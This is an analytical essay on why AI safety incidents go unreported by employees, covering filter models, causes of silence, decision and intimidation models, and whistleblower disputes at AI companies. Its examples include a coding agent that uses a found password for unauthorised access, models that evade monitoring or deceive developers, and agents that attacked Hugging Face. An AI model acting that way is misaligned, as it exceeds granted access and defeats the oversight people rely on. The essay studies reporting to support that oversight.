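# Underreporting bias in AI safety incident reports gathered from employees

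## Employee incident reports in AI companies and how they go missing

Companies that build AI systems learn about some safety problems from automated monitoring and about others from their own staff. Regulators, researchers and the public depend on staff even more heavily, since they see little of what happens inside a company. Underreporting is the gap between the incidents employees could have reported and the incidents they did report. It makes incident counts too low. It also produces selection bias when the reporting probability (the chance that a given incident leads to at least one employee report) depends on what the reports are used to measure. If staff report dramatic failures more readily than quiet ones, readers of the reports will overestimate the share of failures that are dramatic.

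Researchers have studied the underreporting of workplace injuries for decades. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to management or to a compensation programme. The range is wide partly because the studies covered periods from three months to an entire career, and conditions from needlestick wounds to back pain. There is little evidence of this kind from AI companies, so anyone studying them has to use evidence from older industries and check whether the comparison holds.

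### Incidents, near misses and reports

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way a company built, tested or released it, caused harm or created a serious risk of harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event that created a serious risk but caused no harm is both. An employee report is a current or former worker's or contractor's account of an incident, given through any channel inside or outside the company.

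Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to fix one program. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to a system it had no permission to use, and changes a setting there. This is an incident if the change broke something or easily could have. If the password had expired and the login had failed, it would be a near miss.

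A team might drop a planned test of whether a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, because the test would push the release past its announced date. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, the company took a risk by releasing it without knowing that.

Suppose a researcher drafts a memo arguing that the company's monitoring misses a certain kind of model behaviour, and her manager advises her to raise it in a meeting instead of putting it in writing. Whether this counts as an incident depends on how serious the gap in monitoring was, and without the memo, there is no document from which anyone could later judge that.

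Official definitions would treat these events differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts "near harm" events. The EU AI Act's term "serious incident" covers harm that has happened, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, mostly requires harm too, but one clause also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agent with the expired password would probably qualify for the public catalogue but not under either law. On a plain reading, the skipped test and the discouraged memo meet none of these definitions until harm follows.

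This affects near misses most. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect reports of them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats near-miss coverage as a separate criterion when it assesses official reporting arrangements, so a government can have a working incident channel and still fail that criterion.

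### The channels, and why insiders matter

An employee can report an incident to a line manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator, an outside organisation such as a safety group, or a journalist. Legal protection differs by channel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Microsoft policy that lets staff raise concerns about AI governance through the company's existing internal channels, with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity.

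The usual advice is to report internally first. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model from the legal scholar Orly Lobel that follows this order and regards going outside as reasonable once the internal process has failed to respond. In practice, whistleblowers do not always start internally. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% were insiders. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report outside. These figures probably overstate how often people go outside, because people whose complaints a manager quietly resolves do not end up on such lists. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample also contains only people who spoke, so research on silence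 that uses such samples is subject to the same selection bias it tries to study.

Reports from employees matter because some AI incidents leave no public trace. Public catalogues depend on press coverage and a small number of volunteers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in May 2024. Journalists can report on a chatbot that gives a customer terrible advice, but they have no access to a model that only the company's own engineers use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies regularly publish reports on such models, including what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Until companies do so, employees are the main witnesses to incidents involving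 these models.

Automated monitoring catches only some of the incidents that employees don't report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The incidents were faults in live products, and the people who reported them were not necessarily employees, so the figure is better evidence of what monitors miss than of how well staff report. Those faults at least gave monitors something to detect, whereas a skipped test or a discouraged memo triggers no alert.

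### From event to record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must be created and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope.

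Employee reports follow a different order from the public funnel, where the record comes first and somebody discloses it later. Inside a company, the report usually creates the record, so if the employee stays silent, an investigator may find only raw system logs. The employee also judges near the beginning whether the event fits the definition of an incident, alone and often without having read that definition, whereas a database editor makes this judgment at the end with the report in hand. That leaves five steps, which the coding agent from the earlier example can illustrate.

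Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. The agent's log runs to thousands of lines, and the engineer checks only that the program now works before closing the window. Unless she scrolls back, or a colleague wonders why a setting has changed, nobody will know the incident happened.

**The employee must recognise the incident as reportable.** The engineer may see the login and take it for a badly configured password, an ordinary bug. People misjudge what is reportable even when they are the ones injured. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) reviews a survey of hospital cleaning and maintenance staff in Baltimore, in which 39% of the injured workers had left at least one injury unreported. Workers commonly explained that the injury seemed too minor, yet in 64% of 45 responses they said it had required medical care.

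Fear, pressure and the expectation that nothing will happen can keep employees from reporting an incident. Underreporting can be severe. In a study that Azaroff and colleagues review, more than 85% of 98 workers at several industrial sites had a work-related injury or illness, and fewer than 5% of the 98 had officially reported one.

An incident report can go missing when the person who receives it doesn't record it as a separate safety incident. If an engineer reports an incident to her manager in a chat message, he may open a safety ticket, file it as a bug, add it to an older ticket, or just reply with a thumbs-up. Even at semiconductor firms with an exceptional commitment to record keeping, only 61 of 101 sampled cases that met the legal criteria for the injury log appeared in it. At a plant that made baseball caps, managers deliberately kept the injury count down by adding new injuries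 to existing reports.

**Someone passes the record on.** The ticket has to reach whoever is counting incidents, whether that is the safety team, the board, a regulator or the people who run a public database. An employee can also bypass the company's records by going straight to a regulator or a journalist.

The three injury examples from the last steps belong to the "filter model" that Azaroff and colleagues adapted from earlier Australian work by Webb and colleagues. Their chain for official US injury statistics has more than five steps. It separates noticing an injury from connecting it with work, and adds steps in which the worker decides that reporting is desirable and the supervisor accepts the complaint as legitimate. The supervisor's step applies well to AI companies, where a manager can decide that a worrying model behaviour is just a quirk.

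Webb and colleagues predicted that the cases reaching each successive level would be "fewer and more severe", whereas Mengesha and colleagues expect a public database to favour harm that is acute, dramatic, novel and obviously due to AI, and to miss harm that is slow, subtle or diffuse. In a factory these predictions may amount to much the same thing, because severe injuries are usually obvious. In an AI company, a trivial incident can be highly visible, such as a model giving a rude answer in a public demonstration, while a serious one, such as a model quietly evading its monitoring, may show no outward sign. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the factory prediction to AI companies without checking it.

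Losses that look tolerable at each step add up quickly. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only to the incidents that remain after the previous step.

| Step | Chance of passing | Incidents left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.8 | 80 |
| Recognises it as reportable | 0.7 | 56 |
| Reports it | 0.6 | 34 |
| Recipient records it | 0.8 | 27 |
| Someone passes the record on | 0.7 | 19 |

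Multiplying the probabilities for the five steps gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.188, so about four in five incidents go missing even though no single step loses more than 40%. The product of the first three numbers, about 0.34, is the probability that an incident is reported. Out of 100 incidents, someone sees 80 and someone reports 34. Underreporting in the strict sense is the difference between those two numbers, because nobody could have reported the 20 incidents that no one saw.

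If a company removed every fear and pressure, so that everyone who recognised an incident reported it, the final figure would rise from 19 to 31. That would be a large improvement, but more than two thirds of the incidents would still be uncounted. To count the rest, the company would also have to train people to recognise incidents and give managers a proper place to record them.

Extra witnesses raise the chance of a report by less than they would if they acted independently, because colleagues share a manager, a deadline and a sense of what is normal. If three people each had an independent 0.34 chance of noticing, recognising and reporting the same event, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.66³, or about 0.71. If all three would make the same decision, the chance would stay at 0.34. Real teams presumably fall somewhere in between.

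Differences between kinds of incident compound in the same way, and this damages an analysis more than the overall loss does. If one kind passes each of the five steps with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, the first is 1.3 times as likely to pass any one step but 3.5 times as likely to pass all five (59% against 17%). Mengesha and colleagues write that these biases "compound multiplicatively".

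### An employee's silence and a company's non-disclosure

Once an employee has told a manager about an incident, the company knows about it. If the incident then fails to reach a regulator, the cause is the company's conduct, and protecting employees will not fix it. Outsiders can easily confuse this failure with employees not reporting, because both leave the same evidence. In the table, 60% of employees who recognise an incident go on to report it, and the company passes on 70% of its records. If only 42% reported and the company passed on everything, the outsider would still receive 19 incidents. Telling the two cases apart requires the company's own records or a second source (a record that does not rely on employees' willingness to report, such as system logs or an outside audit).

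The term "incident reporting" adds to the confusion because the AI industry often uses it for something other than reports by employees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the association of the largest AI developers, defines it as a formal notification to a government body, triggered by a qualifying event. California's SB 53 likewise requires a developer to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an engineer doesn't tell her employer about an incident, the employer may not know there is anything to report.

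Companies can often lawfully choose not to disclose an incident. The Frontier Model Forum says that not every anomaly or near miss will meet the threshold for formal reporting. It argues that voluntary sharing suits these events better, because very broad duties could obscure important signals and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The argument has some merit, since too many reports can overwhelm a regulator with a small staff. But with such a threshold, regulators may have few incidents on record even when employees report diligently and the company complies with every rule.

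Outsiders can see little of what AI companies do with the incident reports they receive. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, compared companies' published practices as of November 2025 and found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This finding covers only what the companies publish. OpenAI said in its response to the institute's survey that it had formal incident response plans with escalation thresholds, so reports may be escalated far within a company without outsiders learning of it.

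### What people read off a collection of reports

People generally use employee reports to estimate one of four things: the number of incidents, the share that are serious, the change over time, or the difference between companies. Underreporting can make some of these estimates too low and others too high. In an invented example with two companies, exactly one incident in five is serious at each.

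| | Incidents (serious) | Reports (serious) | Serious share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, year 1 | 100 (20) | 36 (12) | 33% |
| Company A, year 2 | 80 (16) | 44 (12) | 27% |
| Company B, year 1 | 200 (40) | 28 (4) | 14% |

In the first year, staff at company A report 60% of serious incidents and 30% of minor ones. The company then opens a reporting channel that staff trust, and the rates rise to 75% and 50%. Staff at company B are afraid to report incidents, especially serious ones, and report 10% of serious incidents and 15% of minor ones.

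The **number of incidents** is too low in every row. This is the safest of the four predictions, but it assumes that someone has removed duplicates and mistaken reports, which can greatly inflate the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched a news-based monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general commentary, three individual cases remained.

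The reported share of incidents that are serious is too high at company A and too low at company B. This error depends on the ratio between the reporting rates for serious and minor incidents, not on how many reports are missing overall. The same applies to types of harm. In two of three large car plants that Azaroff and colleagues discuss, medical records gave rates of sudden injury four to five times higher than the official log did. For arm and hand disorders that develop slowly, the rates were 68 to 93 times higher. The log therefore greatly understated the share of harm that develops slowly.

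The **change over time** has the wrong sign at company A. Incidents fell by 20% and reports rose by 22%. If *N* is the number of incidents, *p* the overall reporting probability and *R* the number of reports, then *R* = *pN*, and so

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*p*₂ / *p*₁) × (*N*₂ / *N*₁).

At company A that gives 1.53 × 0.80 = 1.22. The bias disappears if *p* stays constant, however low it is, so Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. But *p* sometimes changes. US injury rates dropped dramatically in the 1990s, and *Wounding the Messenger*, by Azaroff, Lax and colleagues, argues that insecure jobs and a more vulnerable workforce probably contributed to the apparent decline by keeping workers from reporting. The bias made that trend look better than it was, whereas at company A it makes the trend look worse.

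The reports also reverse the **difference between companies**. Company B has twice as many incidents as company A in the first year but produces fewer reports, so a ranking based on reports would make it look safer. Even a perfect count would need correcting for exposure, the scale on which people use a system, which Mengesha and colleagues point out also affects raw counts. If company B ran five times as many agents as company A, twice the incidents would mean a lower rate per agent.

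Injury researchers have faced this comparison problem with small employers. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees report relatively low injury rates, and Azaroff and colleagues describe the argument that lax record keeping explains this. Smaller firms' higher death rates support that argument, because a death is much harder to leave out of the records than a sprained wrist. Other researchers, however, have found that small workplaces are less hazardous.

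## Why employees stay silent: fear, futility and pressure

An employee who sees an incident and says nothing may be afraid, discouraged, too busy or unaware that there was anything to report. A company that guesses the wrong cause will choose a remedy that changes little. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) searched the psychology and ergonomics literature and sorted the reasons for not reporting into fear, the perceived uselessness of reporting, acceptance of risk and practical obstacles. A similar four-part division suits AI companies.

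Fear of reprisal is the expectation of a penalty for reporting. The penalty may be dismissal and the loss of equity, or a manager who stops offering the employee interesting projects. Futility is the belief that a report will change nothing. Pressure to deliver makes it harder to spare the hour that a report takes, and the report may cause the team to miss its deadline if someone decides to investigate before a release. Some employees also don't see the event as reportable. They may not realise that anything unsafe happened, or they may realise it but assume that the reporting system is for something else.

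Fear, futility, pressure and failure to recognise a problem all leave an outsider with the same missing report, but they differ in what would have led the employee to speak up. The researcher whose manager advised her not to put a gap in the company's monitoring into writing may have stayed silent for any of the first three reasons. Fear stopped her if she would have sent a memo that nobody could trace to her. Futility stopped her if she would have sent it had she expected someone to close the gap. Pressure stopped her if she meant to write it after the launch and never got round to it. Anonymity, an expected fix or more time would not have led the engineer who mistook the coding agent's unauthorised login for a badly configured password to report it, because she didn't think there was anything to report.

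### A rule for the decision to report

Once an employee has recognised an incident as reportable, a simple rule describes her choice. She reports if

*aV* + *M* > *dL* + *c*.

On the left, *a* is the chance that someone acts on the report, *V* is the value she places on that action, and *M* is the moral or personal benefit of speaking, which she gets even if nobody acts. On the right, *d* is the chance that someone identifies her, *L* is the harm she expects from reprisal if identified, and *c* is the time and effort of reporting. These are all her own estimates, so staff may fear reprisal even at a company that has never punished anyone. *V*, *M*, *L* and *c* need a common unit, such as the number of days' pay she would give up to gain or avoid each one.

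Suppose the researcher with the memo puts *a* at 0.5, *V* at 20 and *M* at 4, so the benefit of reporting is 0.5 × 20 + 4 = 14. Few people understand the monitoring system, so she puts *d* at 0.6. She expects to lose a promotion, which she values at 40, and puts the effort of writing the memo at 2. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 40 + 2 = 26, which exceeds the benefit, so she stays silent. An anonymous channel that lowers *d* to 0.1 reduces the expected loss to 6, and she reports. Anonymity may also lower *a*, since it is hard to ask an unknown author follow-up questions. Even if *a* fell to 0.2, the benefit would be 8 and she would still report.

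Anonymity would not persuade an engineer to report an agent that tried an expired password if she heard nothing back after a similar report last year. She puts *a* at 0.05, *V* at 20 and *M* at 1, for a benefit of 2. She has little to fear (*d* = 0.1, *L* = 10), but in launch week the form and follow-up meetings would be a burden of 3, so the total against reporting is 4. Perfect anonymity would reduce that total only to 3, which is still more than the benefit. If she believed the chance of action was 0.3, the benefit would be 7 and she would report under her own name. A form that reduced the burden to 0.5 would also be enough, because the total would then be 1.5.

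The rule suggests which incidents each cause is likely to remove and which remedies have a chance of working.

| Cause | Incidents most likely to go missing | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of reprisal | Those that implicate a manager, or that only a few people knew about | Anonymity; penalties for people who retaliate |
| Futility | Recurring problems, and those that are expensive to fix | Visible action on earlier reports; a reply to everyone who reports |
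| Pressure to deliver | Near misses in a busy week, and anything that could delay a release | A short form; someone outside the product team who decides about delays |
| Not seeing the event as reportable | Corrected mistakes, familiar quirks, events that no rule covers | Training with examples; direct questions; automatic logs |

Employees who don't recognise an incident never consider whether reporting it is worth the risk and effort, so anonymity, promises of action and shorter forms won't get them to report it.

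Strictly, *a* is the difference that her own report makes. If five colleagues saw the same event and each expects another to speak, *a* is small for all of them, and the event might go unreported. A more serious incident can raise *V*, *M* and *L* together, and the rule alone doesn't predict which side will rise more.

### What employees do not tell their superiors

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. The interviewees worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable raising concerns.

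The interviewers let people describe their reasons in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. Most people gave more than one reason, so the percentages overlap. Of the 40, 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on, 25% thought that speaking would make no difference, and 22.5% feared a punishment such as losing their job or a promotion. 20% worried about harming somebody else, such as a colleague who would look bad. In the rule, that worry lowers *M*, and anonymity doesn't remove the worry, because the colleague suffers no matter who sent the report.

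People mentioned negative labels and damaged relationships more often than formal punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label could harm an employee's career because colleagues trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She may then struggle to get their cooperation, and her work may suffer. All this can happen without a manager making any decision that she could challenge under a law against retaliation. Anonymity would protect her, as long as no one found out that she had made the report.

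Employees also pick up fear from one another. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and also felt uneasy about raising it. Some had watched a superior humiliate someone who spoke up, which is how a chilling effect (a fall in reporting by others after an apparent punishment) begins. Milliken and colleagues compare choosing silence to an expected-utility calculation much like the rule above, but they add that frightened people recall information that fits their fear and may therefore exaggerate the danger. If so, a frightened team may estimate *d* and *L* to be well above their true values.

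The sample was a small, fairly young group of volunteers. Much of the silence had nothing to do with safety. Of the interviewees, 37.5% mentioned the competence of a colleague or boss, 27.5% mentioned pay, and 35% mentioned problems with the organisation's processes or performance, the category closest to an AI incident. The interviewers asked only about concerns that people already had, so the study could not detect failures to recognise a problem.

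Futility deserves as much attention as fear, since the two were about equally common in these interviews if fear means formal punishment. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later conducted a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, and found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Experience with earlier reports can produce that sense. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites American research in which workers stayed silent partly because managers had not responded to previous reports. A company that invites more reports without answering the ones it has may lower *a* for the next person.

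### Pressure to deliver

In *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, Probst and Graso (2013) surveyed 212 copper miners in the south-western United States. The miners had experienced an average of 2.84 accidents each and reported 0.49, or roughly one in six. Those who perceived high production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them.

If pressure has both effects, it can reverse a comparison between teams, just as fear did between companies A and B in the earlier example. Probst and Graso also found that miners with a favourable attitude to reporting had fewer accidents and were more likely to report the ones they had. These miners' accidents would then make up too large a share of the record.

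The evidence is a correlation between answers from the same people. A miner who resented his employer might remember both more pressure and more accidents, which would strengthen the correlation even if pressure had no effect on accidents. The evidence also comes from physical work, where the person deciding whether to report is often the one who got hurt. An engineer at an AI company is usually deciding whether to report a risk that other people face, so her *V* may be lower, and pressure might silence her more easily.

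Sometimes employees stay silent only because reporting takes time. In a survey of 7,395 US surgical residents, included in the review by Kyung and colleagues, the non-reporting rate for needlestick injuries was 29%. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* gives the reasons from the same survey: 80.3% cited the time a report takes, and only 7.5% cited pressure not to report. These residents had a direct interest in reporting, since a needlestick can transmit a serious infection. For them, a quicker form would probably increase reporting more than stronger protection from reprisal would.

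Some companies set targets for the number of incidents, which gives people a reason not to report them. According to the trade publication HRZone, an inquiry into Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, estimated that as many as 600 minor accidents and incidents went unreported over five years. Each had kept someone off work for more than three days. Staff feared for their jobs, and contractors felt pressure to meet Network Rail's targets for accident rates. An anonymous channel might have reassured the staff, but the contractors would still have had a reason to keep the number low. An AI company would create the same problem if it rewarded product teams for having few safety incidents.

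Long exposure to pressure can also change what people consider normal. *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety* cites research in which high production targets led employees to regard shortcuts as legitimate. Someone who has come to think skipping a test is normal won't think to report it, and extending the deadline won't immediately change her view.

### Incidents that nobody thinks worth reporting

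Workers report a larger share of injuries in organisations with a good safety climate, but many still go unreported. The Korean paper cites earlier work by Probst and colleagues in which workers left 81% of eligible injuries unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate and 47% in those with a good one.

Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied a Dutch chemical plant that had largely dealt with the obvious obstacles to reporting. It guaranteed that people would not be punished for reporting, and its 200 employees and its contractors filed about two reports a day. Yet in a sample of 50 reports, hardly any described mistakes that people had made and corrected themselves. The researchers asked the operators on one shift to keep a confidential diary of such mistakes for 15 working days and to note whether they would normally have reported each one, and why.

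Twenty-one operators recorded 33 corrected mistakes and would have reported three of them. They gave reasons for not reporting 25 of the others, mostly that there was nothing to learn, that the reporting system was not for such events, or that they had fixed everything without lasting consequences. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, which surprised some of the plant's managers and safety staff. On average, the operators judged that the mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported.

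This single shift at an unusually careful plant shows that workers can leave a whole type of near miss unreported even when they aren't afraid, though it can't show how common fear is elsewhere. An AI company could easily have the same gap in its reports. An engineer who notices that an agent has used the wrong password and revokes it within a minute may well consider the matter closed, although the safety team would want to know how the agent got the password.

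Written rules affect what people recognise as an incident. Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite a study by Lawton and Parker, which found that healthcare staff were more likely to report an event when someone had broken a protocol than when no protocol existed. Many of the tasks that AI companies give to agents are new, and staff may have no protocol to judge them by. A direct question, such as whether an agent used any access this week that nobody had granted it, avoids this problem. The diary worked this way, and it recorded 30 events that the plant would probably never have heard about otherwise.

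### When a wrongdoer threatens the witness

In the rule above, the employee takes the risk of reprisal as given. In the model in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019), the person at fault chooses what reprisal to threaten. The model has a principal who can intervene, an agent (a person, not an AI system) who may misbehave, and a monitor who knows whether the agent did. In an AI company, these might be the board, a product manager and an engineer on the manager's team.

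1. The principal commits to a policy: how often to intervene after a report, and how often without one.
2. The manager decides whether to misbehave and threatens the engineer with a reprisal if the principal intervenes.
3. The engineer decides whether to report.
4. The principal follows the policy. The manager sees any intervention, but not the report, and carries out his threat if one occurs.

If the board intervenes only after a report, the manager knows from any intervention that someone reported. Keeping the engineer's message secret therefore doesn't protect her, because the board's response reveals that she sent it. If the manager's threat works, the engineer stays silent, the board does nothing, and he never has to punish anyone. In the model, a principal who responds too readily to reports can therefore end up receiving none.

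A simplified version with invented payoffs shows how a less predictable response can help. Let *p*₁ be the chance of intervention after a report and *p*₀ the chance without one. The engineer gains *V* from any intervention and *M* from having reported, and she suffers *r* if the manager retaliates. Reporting is worth *M* + *p*₁(*V* − *r*) to her, and silence is worth *p*₀(*V* − *r*). She therefore stays silent if

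*r* > *V* + *M* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Let *V* be 10 and *M* be 6, and suppose the manager's worst possible reprisal would harm her by 20. If the board always intervenes after a report and never otherwise, any threat above 10 + 6/1 = 16 silences her, so the manager can keep her quiet. If the board instead intervenes after 80% of reports and in 30% of cases without one, he would need a threat above 10 + 6/0.5 = 22, which is more than he can carry out, so she reports. Silence no longer fully protects her, because the board may intervene anyway and the manager may blame her for it.

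Under this policy, the board ignores one truthful report in five and spends time investigating teams that nobody has complained about, but it receives information it would never have got otherwise. Surveys that garble individual answers rely on a similar idea.

In the model, a team files no reports if its manager did nothing wrong or if the manager's threat worked. Under the fully responsive policy, neither case leads to an intervention. A board therefore cannot tell from silence alone which kind of manager runs the team.

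This assumes the manager knows he did something wrong, knows who could report it, and will carry out his threat. The dropped safety test in the earlier example fits these assumptions fairly well. The manager knows he cancelled it, only a few people know why, and he would infer from a sudden delay to the release that one of them had spoken.

Many AI incidents don't fit the model well because nobody intended them. When a coding agent logs in to a system without permission, there may be no wrongdoer to threaten anyone, and the manager may not know it happened. The engineer might still stay silent because she gave the agent too much access, or because she expects a delay to irritate people. Silence then has more possible explanations than the two in the model, including that nobody noticed the incident or recognised it as one. Random inspections are still useful, mainly because they can find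 the incident without her report.

In the model, the principal wants to stop the misconduct. The leaders of an AI company want to know about dangerous failures, but they may also want the release to go ahead, which puts them partly in the agent's position. An employee who suspects this has a reason to go to a regulator instead. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers et al., 2020) concludes that technology can reduce some of a whistleblower's risk but that the main constraints are often institutional. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner) argues that existing proposals to protect whistleblowers lack formal privacy guarantees, so technical protection may also be weaker than it looks.

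A manager can trace a report to an employee more easily if the company responds by cancelling a launch than if it changes an access setting, which engineers do all the time. Tracing is harder when more people knew about the problem, since any of 30 people who saw a test result could have reported it. But extra witnesses don't guarantee reliable reports. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) model several witnesses who risk retaliation. They find that reports can become almost uninformative when a judge pools accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence and a conviction brings severe punishment.

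## What is known about silence inside AI companies

Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate what share of incidents their employees report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, tracks six developers. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, none of the six publishes how many reports it receives or what came of them. Evidence of silence comes from contracts, open letters, disputed dismissals and surveys. The most striking survey figure deserves very little weight. The contracts are the best evidence, since OpenAI publicly backed down over them.

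### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and risking the loss of nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down when the press covered the story.

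For a departing employee in Kokotajlo's position, the agreement raised *L*, the harm from reprisal in the rule for the decision to report, to almost $2 million. It bound departing employees and restricted criticism of the company, so it would mostly have kept former employees from talking to journalists and outside groups. It would have had less effect on a current engineer filing an internal safety ticket. Equity usually builds up over time, so the longest-serving employees, who had probably seen the most incidents, also had the most to lose. There is no public count of people who signed and then kept quiet about an incident.

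In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They mainly objected that broad secrecy clauses kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

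The signatories knew the agreements at first hand and had little to gain by complaining, so the letter is good evidence that the obstacle existed. It is poor evidence of how many reports the obstacle prevented, because it describes barriers rather than particular incidents, and because people who sign open letters, like the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, are those who chose to speak.

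OpenAI has since changed its terms. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where the promise is mutual, and that its confidentiality clauses leave staff free to report internally or to a regulator. The 2024 agreements are therefore weak evidence of how much contracts suppress reports at OpenAI now, though staff may still stay silent because losing a job can be expensive.

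### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The dismissals followed a leak investigation. In September a news site had reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the company fired all three a week later.

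The researchers say the reasons they were given were a pretext. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, he says someone told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened the message by mistake and reported it immediately.

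OpenAI says the three people it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and says the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved tool, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

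The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, possibly for legal or privacy reasons, so outsiders have nothing to check. Two earlier disputes are just as hard to judge. In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

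The October dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up whichever account is true, because *d* and *L* in the rule are the employee's own estimates. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to tell an outside assessor, under her own name, about a gap in the company's monitoring. She values the benefit of speaking at 20 days' pay, the effort at 2 and the loss of her job at 500. If she thinks the conversation carries a 2% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is 10 and the total against speaking is 12, so she speaks. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the total is 27 and she stays silent. Her estimate could rise this much just because she no longer knows which conversations break a rule, even if she doesn't believe that OpenAI punishes dissent.

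*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a letter in which the three researchers urge OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Without such rules, a cautious employee would probably give up contact with outsiders first and keep raising concerns with her own team. Reports to outside assessors would then fall more than internal ones.

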